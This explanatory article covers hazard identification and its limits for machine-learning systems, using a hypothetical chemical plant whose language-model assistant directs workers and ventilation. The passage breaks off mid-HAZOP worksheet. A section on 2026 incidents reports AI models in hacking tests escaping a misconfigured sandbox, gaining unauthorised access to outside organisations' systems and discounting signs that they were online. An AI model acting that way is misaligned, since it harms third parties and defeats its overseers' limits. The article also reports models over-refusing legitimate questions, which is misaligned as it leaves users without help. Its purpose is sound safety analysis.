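# Hazard identification by listing, and its limits for machine-learning systems whose failures are not known in advance

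## What hazard identification is and what it takes for granted

Hazard identification is the step in a risk assessment where people write down what could cause harm in a workplace, machine or industrial process, so that they can decide what to do about it. The result is a hazard list, which some industries call a hazard log or risk register. The rest of the assessment depends on this list, because people rate and choose controls for only the hazards on it. A general precaution such as a fire exit may still happen to cover a hazard that nobody wrote down. *Hazard Identification and Assessment*, guidance from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), lists failure to recognise hazards that are present, or that someone could have anticipated, as one of the root causes of workplace injury.

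Hazard identification by listing developed around machines, chemicals and manual work. Engineers now also apply it to systems that contain machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. These models can do harm in ways that nobody foresaw when the list was drafted, so assessors need to examine assumptions that they rarely have to question for ordinary industrial equipment.

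### The terms, in one workshop

A worker cleans metal parts in an open tank of solvent. The solvent is the hazard, a source or state that can lead to harm. Exposure is contact between the hazard and a person, in this case through the vapour she breathes and the liquid that reaches her skin. Harm is the resulting injury or illness, such as a headache, or burns if the vapour ignites. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. A failure mode is a particular way a part, step or function can go wrong. For example, the extraction fan above the tank can stop, or run backwards after a wiring mistake. A control is a measure that removes the hazard or lowers the risk, such as a lid, a stronger fan or gloves. Assessors choose among controls in a fixed order of preference called the hierarchy of controls.

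The solvent can make her ill without any failure mode occurring. On a hot afternoon, there can be too much vapour even when the fan is running, the tank is sound and she is following the written procedure.

Official definitions of a hazard are broadly similar, but some cover more than others. Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm". *Management of health and safety at work*, a code of practice from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for regulations of 1999, includes methods of work and the way an employer organises work. *Guidelines for Hazard Evaluation Procedures* (2008), a handbook from the American chemical engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), has a narrower definition, a physical or chemical condition that could harm people, property or the environment. The difference doesn't matter for a tank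 of solvent. The wider definition is more useful for software, because an assessor who keeps to the narrow one could leave out a wrong instruction on a worker's phone, which is neither a physical nor a chemical condition.

Assessors also have some choice about what to treat as the hazard. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE's account of how it makes decisions as a regulator, gives the example of a flammable substance in storage. One could argue that the "true" hazard is the flammability and that the storage is incidental. HSE prefers to start from the storage, because an employer can change that by keeping none of the substance, keeping less of it, using a safer one, or storing it better. Two competent assessors can therefore write different lists for the same room without either being wrong, which makes it hard to count what a list missed.

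### The sequence and its origins

HSE's *Steps needed to manage risk*, the regulator's current guidance for employers, has five steps. The employer first looks for hazards by walking round the premises, talking to workers and reading old accident and ill-health records, with attention to non-routine jobs such as cleaning and maintenance. The employer then assesses how likely each hazard is to hurt someone, and how badly. The third step is to remove the hazard if possible and otherwise add controls up to the point that is "reasonably practicable", weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it. Fourth, a business with five or more employees must record its significant findings. Finally, the employer reviews the controls to check that they work, and reviews them again whenever staff, substances, equipment or processes change in ways that could bring new risks.

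Two professions arrived at much the same routine. Industrial hygienists, who deal with exposure to chemicals, noise and dust at work, long taught it as "recognise, evaluate, control". In 1994 Harry Ettinger, president of their American association, added "anticipate" at the start to make it a duty to think about hazards that have not yet appeared, and in 2011 the profession added "confirm" at the end. In process safety, which deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases at chemical plants, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) traces the practice to a 1949 US military procedure for analysing failure modes. In 1963 three people at the British company ICI met regularly for several months to go through the design of a new phenol plant, and their method became the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A 1992 US rule then spread such studies across the industry. That rule,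 eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires employers to identify, evaluate and control the hazards of each process it covers.

### A plant with an assistant

The next example is a hypothetical chemical plant, with invented numbers, that uses the same solvent by the tonne. Its managers install an assistant that runs on a language model, a machine-learning model that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The assistant reads 40 gas sensors in three production halls, the shift log, and workers' typed replies. It sends instructions by phone to the 60 people on a shift and can change the speed of 12 ventilation fans. It cannot open valves, start pumps or stop the process, which the operators in the control room still do.

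Some hazards for this system are easy to list, such as a stuck sensor, a stopped fan or a phone with a dead battery. A harder one to list begins with a high gas reading from a sensor in hall B. Most high readings in the shift log turned out to be sensor faults, so the assistant sends two maintenance workers into the hall to replace the sensor, but this time the gas is real. Every component behaved as it normally does, which makes this a contextual failure, meaning a harmful output or action that arises only in some conditions of use, with no component broken.

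### Five assumptions behind the list

Listing works well when five things are true. Assessors seldom state them, because for a solvent tank they are true enough.

An assessor needs a system that divides into parts or steps, each with a stated intended behaviour. The HSE code suggests dividing the work by type (machinery, transport, substances), by area of the site, or operation by operation. In the CCPS glossary, equipment fails when it ceases "to operate as specified", and a deviation is a process condition outside design limits, safe operating limits or standard procedures. A fan has a rated airflow, so "too little air" has a definite meaning. A trained model divides into layers and numerical weights, but nobody can state what each weight is intended to do. Giving the intended behaviour of the whole model as "give workers safe instructions" only restates the aim.

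Listing hazards also assumes that the kinds of failure are already known. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which descends from the 1949 procedure, covers "known types of component failures" in CCPS's definition, and checklists are almost by definition drawn from experience. This assumption was becoming less reliable even before machine learning. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), a paper on the process industry, engineers have traditionally treated safety as a problem of things failing, while other causes of accidents have become more important as plants have grown more complex. Trained models add further causes. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter in a textbook on machine-learning engineering, describes image models that mistake dogs for wolves when there is snow behind them, because the training photographs of wolves tended to have snow in them. A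 list of failure modes drawn from maintenance records would not have included snow.

Experience with hardware is also misleading because a model's mistakes cluster. Steel axles break more or less independently of one another, so an engineer can reason about their failure rate and add a spare. The same chapter describes an obstacle detector for trains that is right 99.99 percent of the time on average but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. A second copy would miss them too, and models trained separately on the same data tend to make similar mistakes.

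Hazard identification also assumes that the conditions of use stay the same, or at least that someone notices when they change. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Training methods tend to achieve a low overall error rate by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases, so errors rise if those cases become common. This can happen when a medical imaging system moves from a university hospital to one that treats mainly veterans. A maintenance shutdown at the plant would also cause a shift, because for two weeks the halls are full of contractors, half the sensors are offline, and the log fills with entries unlike those of any normal month.

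Hazard identification in process safety mostly deals with causes that do not seek out weaknesses, though CCPS does include sabotage among external events. Solvent vapour, for example, spreads where the air takes it, whether or not the assessors listed it. A trained model is also open to adversarial failures, which someone deliberately searches for and triggers. *Planning for Mistakes* mentions a sticker on a station platform that a train's detector consistently mistakes for an obstacle, so that the train cannot run. A low average error rate offers little reassurance against such failures, because the attacker chooses the inputs. A model that scored 99.99 percent in testing can be wrong most of the time under attack.

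The last assumption is that any hazard left off the list is minor. Two rules in the HSE code make this assumption look safer than it is. Employers can usually ignore insignificant risks, and they need not anticipate unforeseeable ones, meaning risks that a competent assessor could not have been expected to think of. Assessors have examined the insignificant risks and found them small, but nobody has examined the unforeseeable ones, so their size is unknown. The second rule is a sensible limit on legal duty, but it is not evidence about severity. In its 2001 document, HSE defends a limit of this sort on the ground that formally addressing every hazard would be a largely useless burden. AIChE warns that even in conventional plants, teams neglect rare events with grave consequences. There is still less reason to expect the omissions to be minor with the assistant, because a trivial instruction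 and a lethal one go out through the same channel and can differ by a word. The assistant's reach, which is 60 phones and 12 fans, limits the harm, and the list does not change that reach.

### Why a trained model has no full specification

The lack of a stated intended behaviour is the most fundamental of the five. If x is everything a component receives and f(x) is its response, a full specification gives the set A(x) of acceptable responses for every possible x. The component fails at x when f(x) lies outside A(x). For a fan, the data sheet specifies A(x) by giving the minimum and maximum airflow at each setting.

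The National Academies describe the data as what specifies a trained model's behavior. Each training example gives an acceptable response for one input, and a finite set of examples leaves A(x) unspecified for all other inputs. Collecting data for every combination of inputs is not feasible, so the specification is always incomplete. In the invented plant example, if each of the 40 sensors is rounded to ten levels, there are 10^40 possible sets of readings. A million training examples would cover at most one in 10^34 of them, and the text typed into the log adds still more possible inputs.

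When an input falls between two training examples, safety depends on the system giving a response between the responses to those examples. This makes sense for fan speeds. If 20 parts per million of vapour calls for half speed and 60 for full speed, then 40 calls for about three-quarters speed. But there is nothing halfway between "stay at your post" and "leave the hall". A language model also has the problem that people wrote most of its training text without a chemical plant in mind. Where the data do cover a situation, they mostly show what people write about it, which can differ from what is safe to tell a worker.

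It may be unclear whether an output is a failure. Suppose vapour in hall A is low but rising, and the assistant tells two workers to finish transferring solvent before they leave. One engineer calls that a dangerous delay, but another points out that abandoning a transfer halfway can cause a spill. *Planning for Mistakes* treats this as normal for trained models, where often nobody can say what the correct prediction would have been.

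Under the American rule, an employer must follow written procedures to manage every change to a process's technology or equipment, except for a "replacement in kind", which the eCFR text defines as one that satisfies the design specification. A new fan of the same rating qualifies. When the assistant's supplier sends a new version of the model, there is no full specification to check it against, so the cautious reading is that every new version counts as a change.

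Engineers can still specify a good deal about the system around the model. The rule "No fan in a hall runs below half speed while any sensor there reads above 20 parts per million" (an invented limit) is exact, and a simple program can enforce it without an explanation of why the model set a lower speed. The textbook chapter makes the same point with driverless trains, which run on fenced track and have pressure sensors in their doors, so that a mistake by the vision model need not hurt anyone. Such a requirement catches a whole class of errors that nobody listed. It works for the fans because their settings are a handful of numbers, but it is much less effective for the phone messages, which are open-ended text.

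### The reply from safety engineering

Safety engineers can fairly answer much of this by saying that they never claimed their lists were complete. Completeness, the share of the hazards present that a list contains, has been an acknowledged problem for decades. In 2001 HSE described incomplete identification as "a well-recognised weakness in risk assessment". It called the problem ignorance and distinguished it from uncertainty, in which assessors know the relevant factors but cannot determine the likelihood or the effects precisely. To remedy ignorance, it proposed involving more disciplines and communities and exposing the thinking to other views early. HSE also declined to treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there was none, though it allowed that a persistent lack of evidence, after thorough efforts to find the risk, "may be indicative". The CCPS handbook covers the limitations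 of hazard evaluation in its opening chapter.

The profession also treated a list as open to revision. The HSE code says assessment "should not be a once-and-for-all activity". The American rule requires a team to update and revalidate each process hazard analysis at least every five years, and to investigate incidents that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release.

This is historically accurate, and the better practitioners did not claim that their hazard lists were complete, as some critics suppose. It is more doubtful that periodic review can work as well for a trained model. A review is usually prompted by a scheduled date, an accident or near miss, or a change that someone has noticed. Changes to a conventional plant tend to be traceable, because somebody has to order a part and fit it. But the assistant's conditions of use can change within a week, for example when workers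 start to reply in abbreviations or a contractor's crew writes in another language. Neither change is an accident or a modification to the plant, and a five-year review could come long after both. HSE's other remedy, involving more people, suits the assistant better, because the workers who receive its messages will often be the first to notice an odd one.

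## Deciding what the assessment covers

An assessment starts with a statement of where the system will run, what it is for, who will use it and in what conditions. The people who install a language model can write this statement, even though nobody can write a full specification for the model. The statement determines where the assessors look, so they will probably never list a hazard outside its limits, however dangerous it is.

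### The boundary and the intended use

The system boundary separates what the team will analyse from what it takes as given. For a fan, the boundary can follow the equipment (motor, blades, duct and switch). For the plant's assistant, that boundary would be too small. The assistant cannot open a valve, but it can send an operator an instruction to open one, and she may well do so. The boundary therefore has to include the people who act on the assistant's messages and whatever they can operate. It should also include the workers who write in the shift log and the supplier who can replace the model, since both affect what the assistant does.

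Assessors can leave something out if another assessment covers it, but they need to check that it still does. Suppose the plant's existing ventilation study assumes that an operator sets the fan speeds. Once the assistant takes over the fans, that assumption is false, and neither assessment covers a wrong fan speed.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, takes its definition of intended purpose from EU law. The intended purpose is the use that the provider (roughly, the company that supplies the system) intends, including the context and conditions. The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation all define that purpose. If the provider promises in a brochure that the system will help in any emergency, then emergencies are part of the intended purpose, even if the manual doesn't mention them.

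Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that can result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. According to the draft, misuse can be intentional. For example, a worker who reports a working sensor as faulty to stop the alarms and finish a job misuses the assistant on purpose, and an experienced supervisor could predict it.

### A statement for the plant assistant

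A usable statement can fit on one page. All the details in this one are invented.

| Item | Content |
| --- | --- |
| System | The model and its written instructions, 40 gas sensors, the shift log, the phones, the controls of 12 fans, the people who receive messages and the equipment they can operate |
| Intended use | Warning workers about gas, telling them where to go, scheduling sensor repairs, adjusting ventilation in three halls |
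| Outside the intended use | Medical advice, permission to enter a tank, instructions during a fire (the control room handles all of these) |
| Users | 60 workers on a shift, control-room operators, maintenance staff and contractors, some of whom read English slowly or type in gloves |
| Operating conditions | Normal production, at least 36 of the 40 sensors reporting, phone coverage in every hall, messages in English or Polish |
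| Misuse to consider | False reports of sensor faults, requests for permission to enter a tank, borrowed phones, workers who stop carrying their own gas meters because the assistant is usually right |
| Assumptions to check | The assistant has no route to valves, pumps or the internet; the fans go to full speed if it stops; the supplier gives notice before changing the model |

The team still has to address hazards from the uses listed as outside the intended purpose. A worker whose colleague has just collapsed will ask the assistant for help if that is what she has at hand, so the team must decide how it should reply. The condition about 36 sensors is useful because a simple program can check it at any time. "Normal production" is less useful because two shift managers could disagree about whether it includes a partial restart.

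### Harm with nothing broken

The statement also has to support a search for contextual failures such as the one in hall B. The car industry has a standard for such failures, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers vehicles that behave dangerously without malfunctioning, for instance because they cannot perceive their surroundings correctly or because they cope badly with varied inputs. According to its introduction, these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. The industry's older standard, ISO 26262 on functional safety, deals with malfunctions. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that it implicitly assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent, an assumption that ISO 21448 drops.

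The standard attributes such behaviour to a functional insufficiency in the specification or the performance. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of an automated driving system that cannot handle uncommon motorway signs because its specification omits them. (SOTIF is the usual abbreviation of the standard's title.) An obstacle detector that misses too many objects has a performance insufficiency.

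An insufficiency may do no harm for years, until a specific condition of a scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it and so leads to hazardous behaviour. A triggering condition is often a combination. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that when a detector misses an object, the triggering condition includes the object itself and whatever else contributed, such as bad weather or the object's unusual appearance.

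In the plant's hall B case, the triggering condition was real gas together with a log in which most high readings had turned out to be sensor faults. The insufficiency was in the specification, which did not require the assistant to treat every high reading as real until someone outside the hall had ruled out gas. The plant cannot prevent that triggering condition from recurring, but it can add this requirement to the specification.

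Language models have insufficiencies of their own. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tested a language model as part of a vehicle's controls. It classed these behaviours as hazard-relevant: refusals, occasional very long delays, actions based on badly garbled speech recognition, and sideways manoeuvres in response to requests about speed. The sample size was only 30, too small to generalise from, according to the paper, but enough for a hazard list, because an assessor only needs to know that a failure can occur. The plant's team should therefore list a refusal to answer, and an answer that arrives a minute late while gas is rising.

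The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which another car standard covers, and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. Both exclusions would be a mistake at the plant. ISO (2021), an earlier draft, gives the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. The worker who files a false fault report is doing something similar, and the plant needs to include him on its list. It also needs a separate kind of search for deliberate attackers.

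The standard was written for road vehicles, so applying it to a chemical plant is an analogy. *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, an ISO committee draft, also extends the approach beyond road vehicles, to machines such as excavators. A second edition of the road-vehicle standard reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) numbers these areas and describes identifying a hazard as moving it from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating it as moving it to area 1.

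| Area | Scenarios | Activity meant to shrink it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Known, safe | None, since this area should grow |
| 2 | Known, unsafe | Redesign, or limits on use, until the risk is acceptable |
| 3 | Unknown, unsafe | Search by testing, simulation and monitoring in use |
| 4 | Unknown, safe | No separate effort, since the search for unsafe scenarios also turns up safe ones |

The hall B case is now in area 2, and the new rule should move it to area 1. Nobody can give a current example from area 3, because describing a scenario makes it known, but some past accidents may have belonged there. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi behind a long bus with a pivot in the middle. The robotaxi's tracking system followed the front half of the bus and ignored the back half, and the robotaxi drove into the bus. If the developers had not thought of that situation before the crash, it belonged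 in area 3 until then.

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) emphasise in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the amount of risk. Suppose area 2 for the plant holds ten scenarios, nine that each occur once in ten years and one that occurs every week. Fixing the nine rare ones shrinks the area by 90 percent but prevents fewer than 2 percent of the hazardous events. The weekly one should be fixed first unless the rare ones are far more severe.

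Area 3 is the difficult one, because the developer has to show that the remaining risk is low without knowing what it consists of. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard gives no number or probability of hazardous scenarios but suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk. Simulation is one way to look for hazardous scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) has software generate layouts of obstacles and narrow passages, runs a simulated vehicle through each, and flags a layout as an area 3 scenario if the vehicle breaks a safety limit. A search like this can find dangerous combinations that no engineer imagined, but only combinations of things the simulator contains, so a simulated plant with no shift log would never have produced the hall B case.

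Koopman and Widen also object that ISO 21448 provides for experiment and revision but still relies on developers being able to make the specification complete enough before release. They add that it concentrates on what the vehicle does, and so mainly on crashes. In San Francisco, robotaxis sometimes stopped when they met a situation they could not handle, which looks safe if the assessment covers only the car. The city's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its operations. None definitively led to an injury, but the delays put other people at risk. The plant's plan to run the fans at full speed whenever the assistant stops needs the same scrutiny, because the air blown out of hall A may reach the yard where evacuated workers gather.

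### What EU law requires

Article 9 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, makes providers of high-risk systems run a risk management process. In the text that AI Act Explorer reproduces, paragraph 2 has four steps:

- identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose
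- estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in that use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse
- evaluate other risks that show up in data gathered after release
- adopt measures against the risks identified in the first step

The duty to identify risks mentions only intended use, and misuse first appears in the duty to evaluate them. This should make little practical difference, because a provider can't evaluate a risk without first identifying it. Paragraph 3 sets a more important limit by confining the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. A badly lit staircase on the plant's evacuation route is therefore outside Article 9, though the plant's ordinary workplace assessment must still cover it.

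These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems inside products that fall under EU product-safety law. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. Cooley, another law firm, attributes the longer delay, for stand-alone systems, mainly to the late arrival of technical standards. Most of the high-risk requirements will instead apply to machine makers through the EU's Machinery Regulation, under rules that the European Commission must adopt by 2 August 2028.

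It is unclear from the description so far whether the plant's assistant would be legally classified as high-risk, or who its provider would be. A company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name counts as a provider, so the provider's duties could fall on the plant.

The May 2026 CEN-CENELEC draft, prEN 18228, would set out a procedure for applying Article 9. The provider first identifies the system's intended purpose, then its foreseeable misuse and the characteristics that affect risk, and then the hazards. The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life cycle, but not risks to the organisation itself, such as lost revenue. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels.

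The draft's cover carries a warning that it is not a European Standard and may change without notice. Germany's public enquiry on it ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the page for the draft from DIN, the German standards body. A company that complies with a finished harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the Act's requirements. Following a draft doesn't create that presumption, so for now the plant can use prEN 18228 only as a guide.

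### Whether "reasonably foreseeable" excuses an omission

The wording of Article 9 counts against the argument that a provider had no duty to list a hazard it had not foreseen. The article names known risks and reasonably foreseeable risks separately, and the second phrase would add nothing if it covered only risks the provider had already thought of.

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets foreseeable risks as those a reasonable provider ought to predict, given current understanding of human behaviour and the setting. This reading requires developers to research their users and the places where the system will run. Teichmann compares the test to negligence, where people can be liable for harm they failed to foresee but should have. A provider therefore cannot excuse omitting a hazard by saying it did not look for it.

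The argument for a narrower duty also has some support. The word "reasonably" must exclude something, and Britain's workplace rules likewise do not expect employers to anticipate the unforeseeable. Teichmann notes that one of the Act's recitals does not require providers to give a model specific additional training to deal with foreseeable misuse. If a system accepts any text as input, no provider could meet a duty to search without limit.

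Much of the disagreement depends on how specifically one describes the hazard. Koopman and Widen report a case in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which struck her, stopped, lost track of her and then pulled over with her underneath. The company tried to portray this as an unforeseeable freak event. The exact sequence may have been unforeseeable, but Koopman and Widen object that the car moved off without first establishing where the injured person was, and a competent assessor could be expected to anticipate that hazard without imagining the exact sequence.

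The same applies in hall B. Most assessors would predict that the assistant might some day send someone into gas, but few would predict that a run of sensor faults in a log would lead it to send two people into real gas. Article 9 does not specify how detailed the description must be, but it is better to hold a provider to the broader one, because that is often enough to choose a control. For example, a rule that nobody enters a hall on the assistant's instruction alone works whatever the reason for the bad instruction.

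A practical test is whether a competent team would have found the hazard with methods that were customary and affordable at the time. For the plant, these might be a day of interviews with shift workers, a few hundred trial messages and a reading of published incidents (the amounts are invented). By this test, "reasonably foreseeable" requires a wider search than most companies would choose to make, and the search will have to widen as automated testing becomes cheaper. No court has yet applied Article 9 to a provider, so this test is an interpretation and not settled law.

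### An operational design domain for AI

Developers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, the conditions a vehicle is designed for, such as motorways in clear weather. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the idea to AI systems in general. She argued that most AI audits examine general properties of a model without specifying where people will use it, and that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that evaluating its risk becomes intractable. She contrasted this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

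Khlaaf's version of the domain has five categories: the application, the people involved, how the system takes in data and affects the world, the protected characteristics of those people, and the assets at stake. Assessors must consider every category, even where they see no risk. At the plant, this would fill gaps in the one-page statement. Her list of protected characteristics includes disability and pregnancy. A deaf worker could miss a phone's alarm, and the usual vapour limit might be too high for a pregnant worker. Khlaaf also wants a precise account of what each human in the loop is there to do. An operator who must approve every fan change, with only three seconds for each, provides little protection.

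One objection is that general-purpose models have no bounded use. The model behind the assistant can also discuss contract law or write poems, and a domain covering everything it can do would exclude nothing. In response, Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. This suits the plant, which does not need to know how well the model handles contract law. It is less helpful to the company that sells the model, which cannot foresee all its customers' uses.

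A second difficulty is that the model may respond to requests outside the plant's stated domain, even when that domain is narrow. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured this by giving 20 open-weight models written instructions that confined them to one of 21 jobs, then asking questions outside that job. Three of the larger models refused an average of 88 percent of plainly off-topic questions, but only 4 to 29 percent, depending on the model, when the questions were reworded to look relevant.

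Stricter models refused questions they should have accepted. One from the Mistral family refused nearly every plainly off-topic question, but it accepted only 73 percent of the questions that belonged to its job. At the plant, such a refusal could leave a worker without a warning. The off-topic questions in the study were harmless quiz items and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The trade-off is still worth testing for, because a plant that tightens its instructions to keep the model from answering off-topic questions may cause it to refuse more legitimate ones.

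A person or the system itself must therefore enforce the domain. Koopman and Widen observe that older safety practice often left this to human judgement, such as a pilot's decision to avoid extreme weather. When no human has that role, the system must be able to refuse to start outside its domain, and it must respond safely when conditions suddenly push it out. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents. If W_ODD is the certified part of the set of all situations, W, then an action outside W_ODD voids every guarantee that depended on staying inside it. A deterministic check decides whether an action is inside W_ODD, but according to the paper, the check may become unreliable when conditions drift from those at certification.

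A rough calculation shows what is at stake. The plant's two-week maintenance shutdown, when half the sensors are offline, is outside the stated conditions and takes up 3.8 percent of the year. Suppose the assistant stays on and harmful instructions are 20 times as frequent in those two weeks as in normal production (an invented ratio). The shutdown then accounts for about 44 percent of the year's harmful instructions:

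(0.038 × 20) / (0.038 × 20 + 0.962 × 1) ≈ 0.44

An assessment that covers only normal production would miss nearly half the problem. The plant could use a program to count the working sensors. Whenever fewer than 36 report, the program would run the fans at full speed and hand the messages over to the control room.

Engineers can also derive a domain from records instead of writing it by hand, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes. This could correct a written domain that reflects how managers imagine the plant rather than how it runs. But a domain derived from eleven ordinary months of records would also leave out the shutdown, so someone would still have to ask what happens during it.

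### A false boundary in 2026

Even a clearly stated boundary can be wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic and the outside partner that built the test environments assumed the environments were closed off, and the models were told in their written instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to outside organisations.

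Neither the company nor its partner noticed at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two. On 21 July OpenAI reported that its own models had broken out of a test environment, which led Anthropic to start searching its records for similar incidents two days later. It reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents within a day. The two affected organisations that it could reach had not detected anything.

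That search missed a set of records, and staff found a fourth incident in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation group that was to investigate. It had happened in January, about six months before anyone started looking. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

In July the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Its pre-release tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within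 its limits. In ISO 21448's terms, that combination was in area 3.

It is also not enough for the boundary to describe the connection correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers deliberately gave a model internet access and it took unauthorised actions online. The testers already knew about the connection, so they would have learned nothing new by checking for open connections. The instructions in Anthropic's four cases had a related gap because they did not state which systems were in scope.

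Anthropic acknowledged in July that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. The plant can run this kind of check for the last row of its statement. Before launch, an engineer can log in with the assistant's credentials and try to open a valve, start a pump and load a public web page. The process should be shut down first, in case an attempt succeeds. The engineer should repeat the test after every change to the network.

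## Listing hazards by task, deviation and component

Once the team has written down the boundary, it can list the hazards inside it. Three common methods divide this work differently. In a job hazard analysis, assessors follow the steps of a worker's task. In a HAZOP, they look for departures from what the designers intended. In an FMEA, they work out how each component could fail.

One small part of the plant is enough to compare the three ways of listing hazards. Hall C has four of the 12 fans, and heating the fresh air they bring in is expensive in winter. The assistant therefore lowers the fans from full speed to half when the hall's sensors have read below 10 parts per million for half an hour and the shift log shows nobody working there. Once a week a worker goes in to change the cartridge in a solvent filter, and changing it releases vapour. These details and all the worksheet entries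 and scores for the plant below are invented.

### Job hazard analysis

An assessor first has to choose a job. OSHA's *Job Hazard Analysis* (2002) gives priority to jobs with high injury rates, jobs that could cause a severe injury even if they never have, jobs in which one simple mistake could be disastrous, and jobs that have recently changed. The filter change qualifies because the assistant now controls the air the worker breathes.

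Next, the assessor watches the job and writes down each step. OSHA's *Identifying Hazard Control Options*, a worksheet with instructions, recommends watching several workers, because their accounts of the same job can be surprisingly different. It also recommends telling them that the purpose is to study the job, not their performance. The assessor then considers what could hurt someone at each step and names a control.

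| Step | Hazard | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write the job in the shift log | The worker forgets, so the fans stay at half speed | A door switch that sets the fans to full speed |
| Enter hall C | Vapour from an earlier leak | A portable gas meter, read at the door |
| Open and drain the filter housing | Concentrated vapour at face height, splashes on skin | An extraction hood over the filter, gloves |
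| Swap the cartridge | A heavy lift with a twist of the back | A small hoist |
| Carry the old cartridge away | It gives off vapour along the route | A lidded bin beside the filter |

Entries this short leave out much of what OSHA wants in a hazard description: the place, the person affected, the trigger, the outcome and any contributing factors. The entry for opening the housing could read, "In hall C, a worker opens the filter housing while the fans are at half speed, breathes concentrated vapour and passes out." The contributing factor sometimes points to an easy control. In OSHA's bakery example, a pallet blocks the way to the bin, so a worker drops empty flour bags on the floor, where people can trip over them. The bakery can address this by moving the pallet.

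The method's main limit is that the assessor follows the job as planned. Someone who watches five filter changes will probably see the fans at full speed all five times. Lowering the fan speed is not a step in any worker's job, so it gets no row. The electrician who goes into hall C to fetch a ladder gets no row either, because he has no job there to analyse. Asking what could go wrong at each step catches some of these cases, as the first row shows, but only if someone thinks of them. OSHA's *Resources on Job Hazard Analysis* suggests having workers swap jobs, since a newcomer may notice hazards that the regular worker overlooks.

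### HAZOP

A HAZOP team works from the plant's design, dividing it into nodes, usually pipes and vessels, and stating the design intent of each. It then combines guide words with parameters such as flow or temperature to produce deviations, so that "no" and "flow" give "no flow". For each deviation the team looks for causes, follows the consequences, notes the existing safeguards and decides whether someone needs to act. According to the NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), an Australian government guide, the meeting is meant to find problems, and the team should leave hard solutions for later.

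Primatech, a firm that sells HAZOP training and software, points out that a node can also be a control loop. Here the node is the control of the four fans in hall C. The team states the design intent: "When vapour has stayed below 10 parts per million for half an hour and the hall is empty, lower all four fans to half speed. Return them to full speed before anyone enters." Writing this down already exposes a hazard, because the assistant has only the log, which doesn't show whether the hall is empty.

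| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Fans stay at full speed | Lost network connection | Wasted heat | None needed |
| More | Fans drop far below half speed | The assistant sends 5 percent instead of 50 | Vapour collects around the filter | Program that enforces half speed above 20 parts per million |
| Less | Fans drop only to 80 percent | Worn speed controller | Some wasted heat | None needed |
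| As well as | Fans in hall B slow down too | One command covers both halls | Workers in hall B breathe more vapour | Same program |
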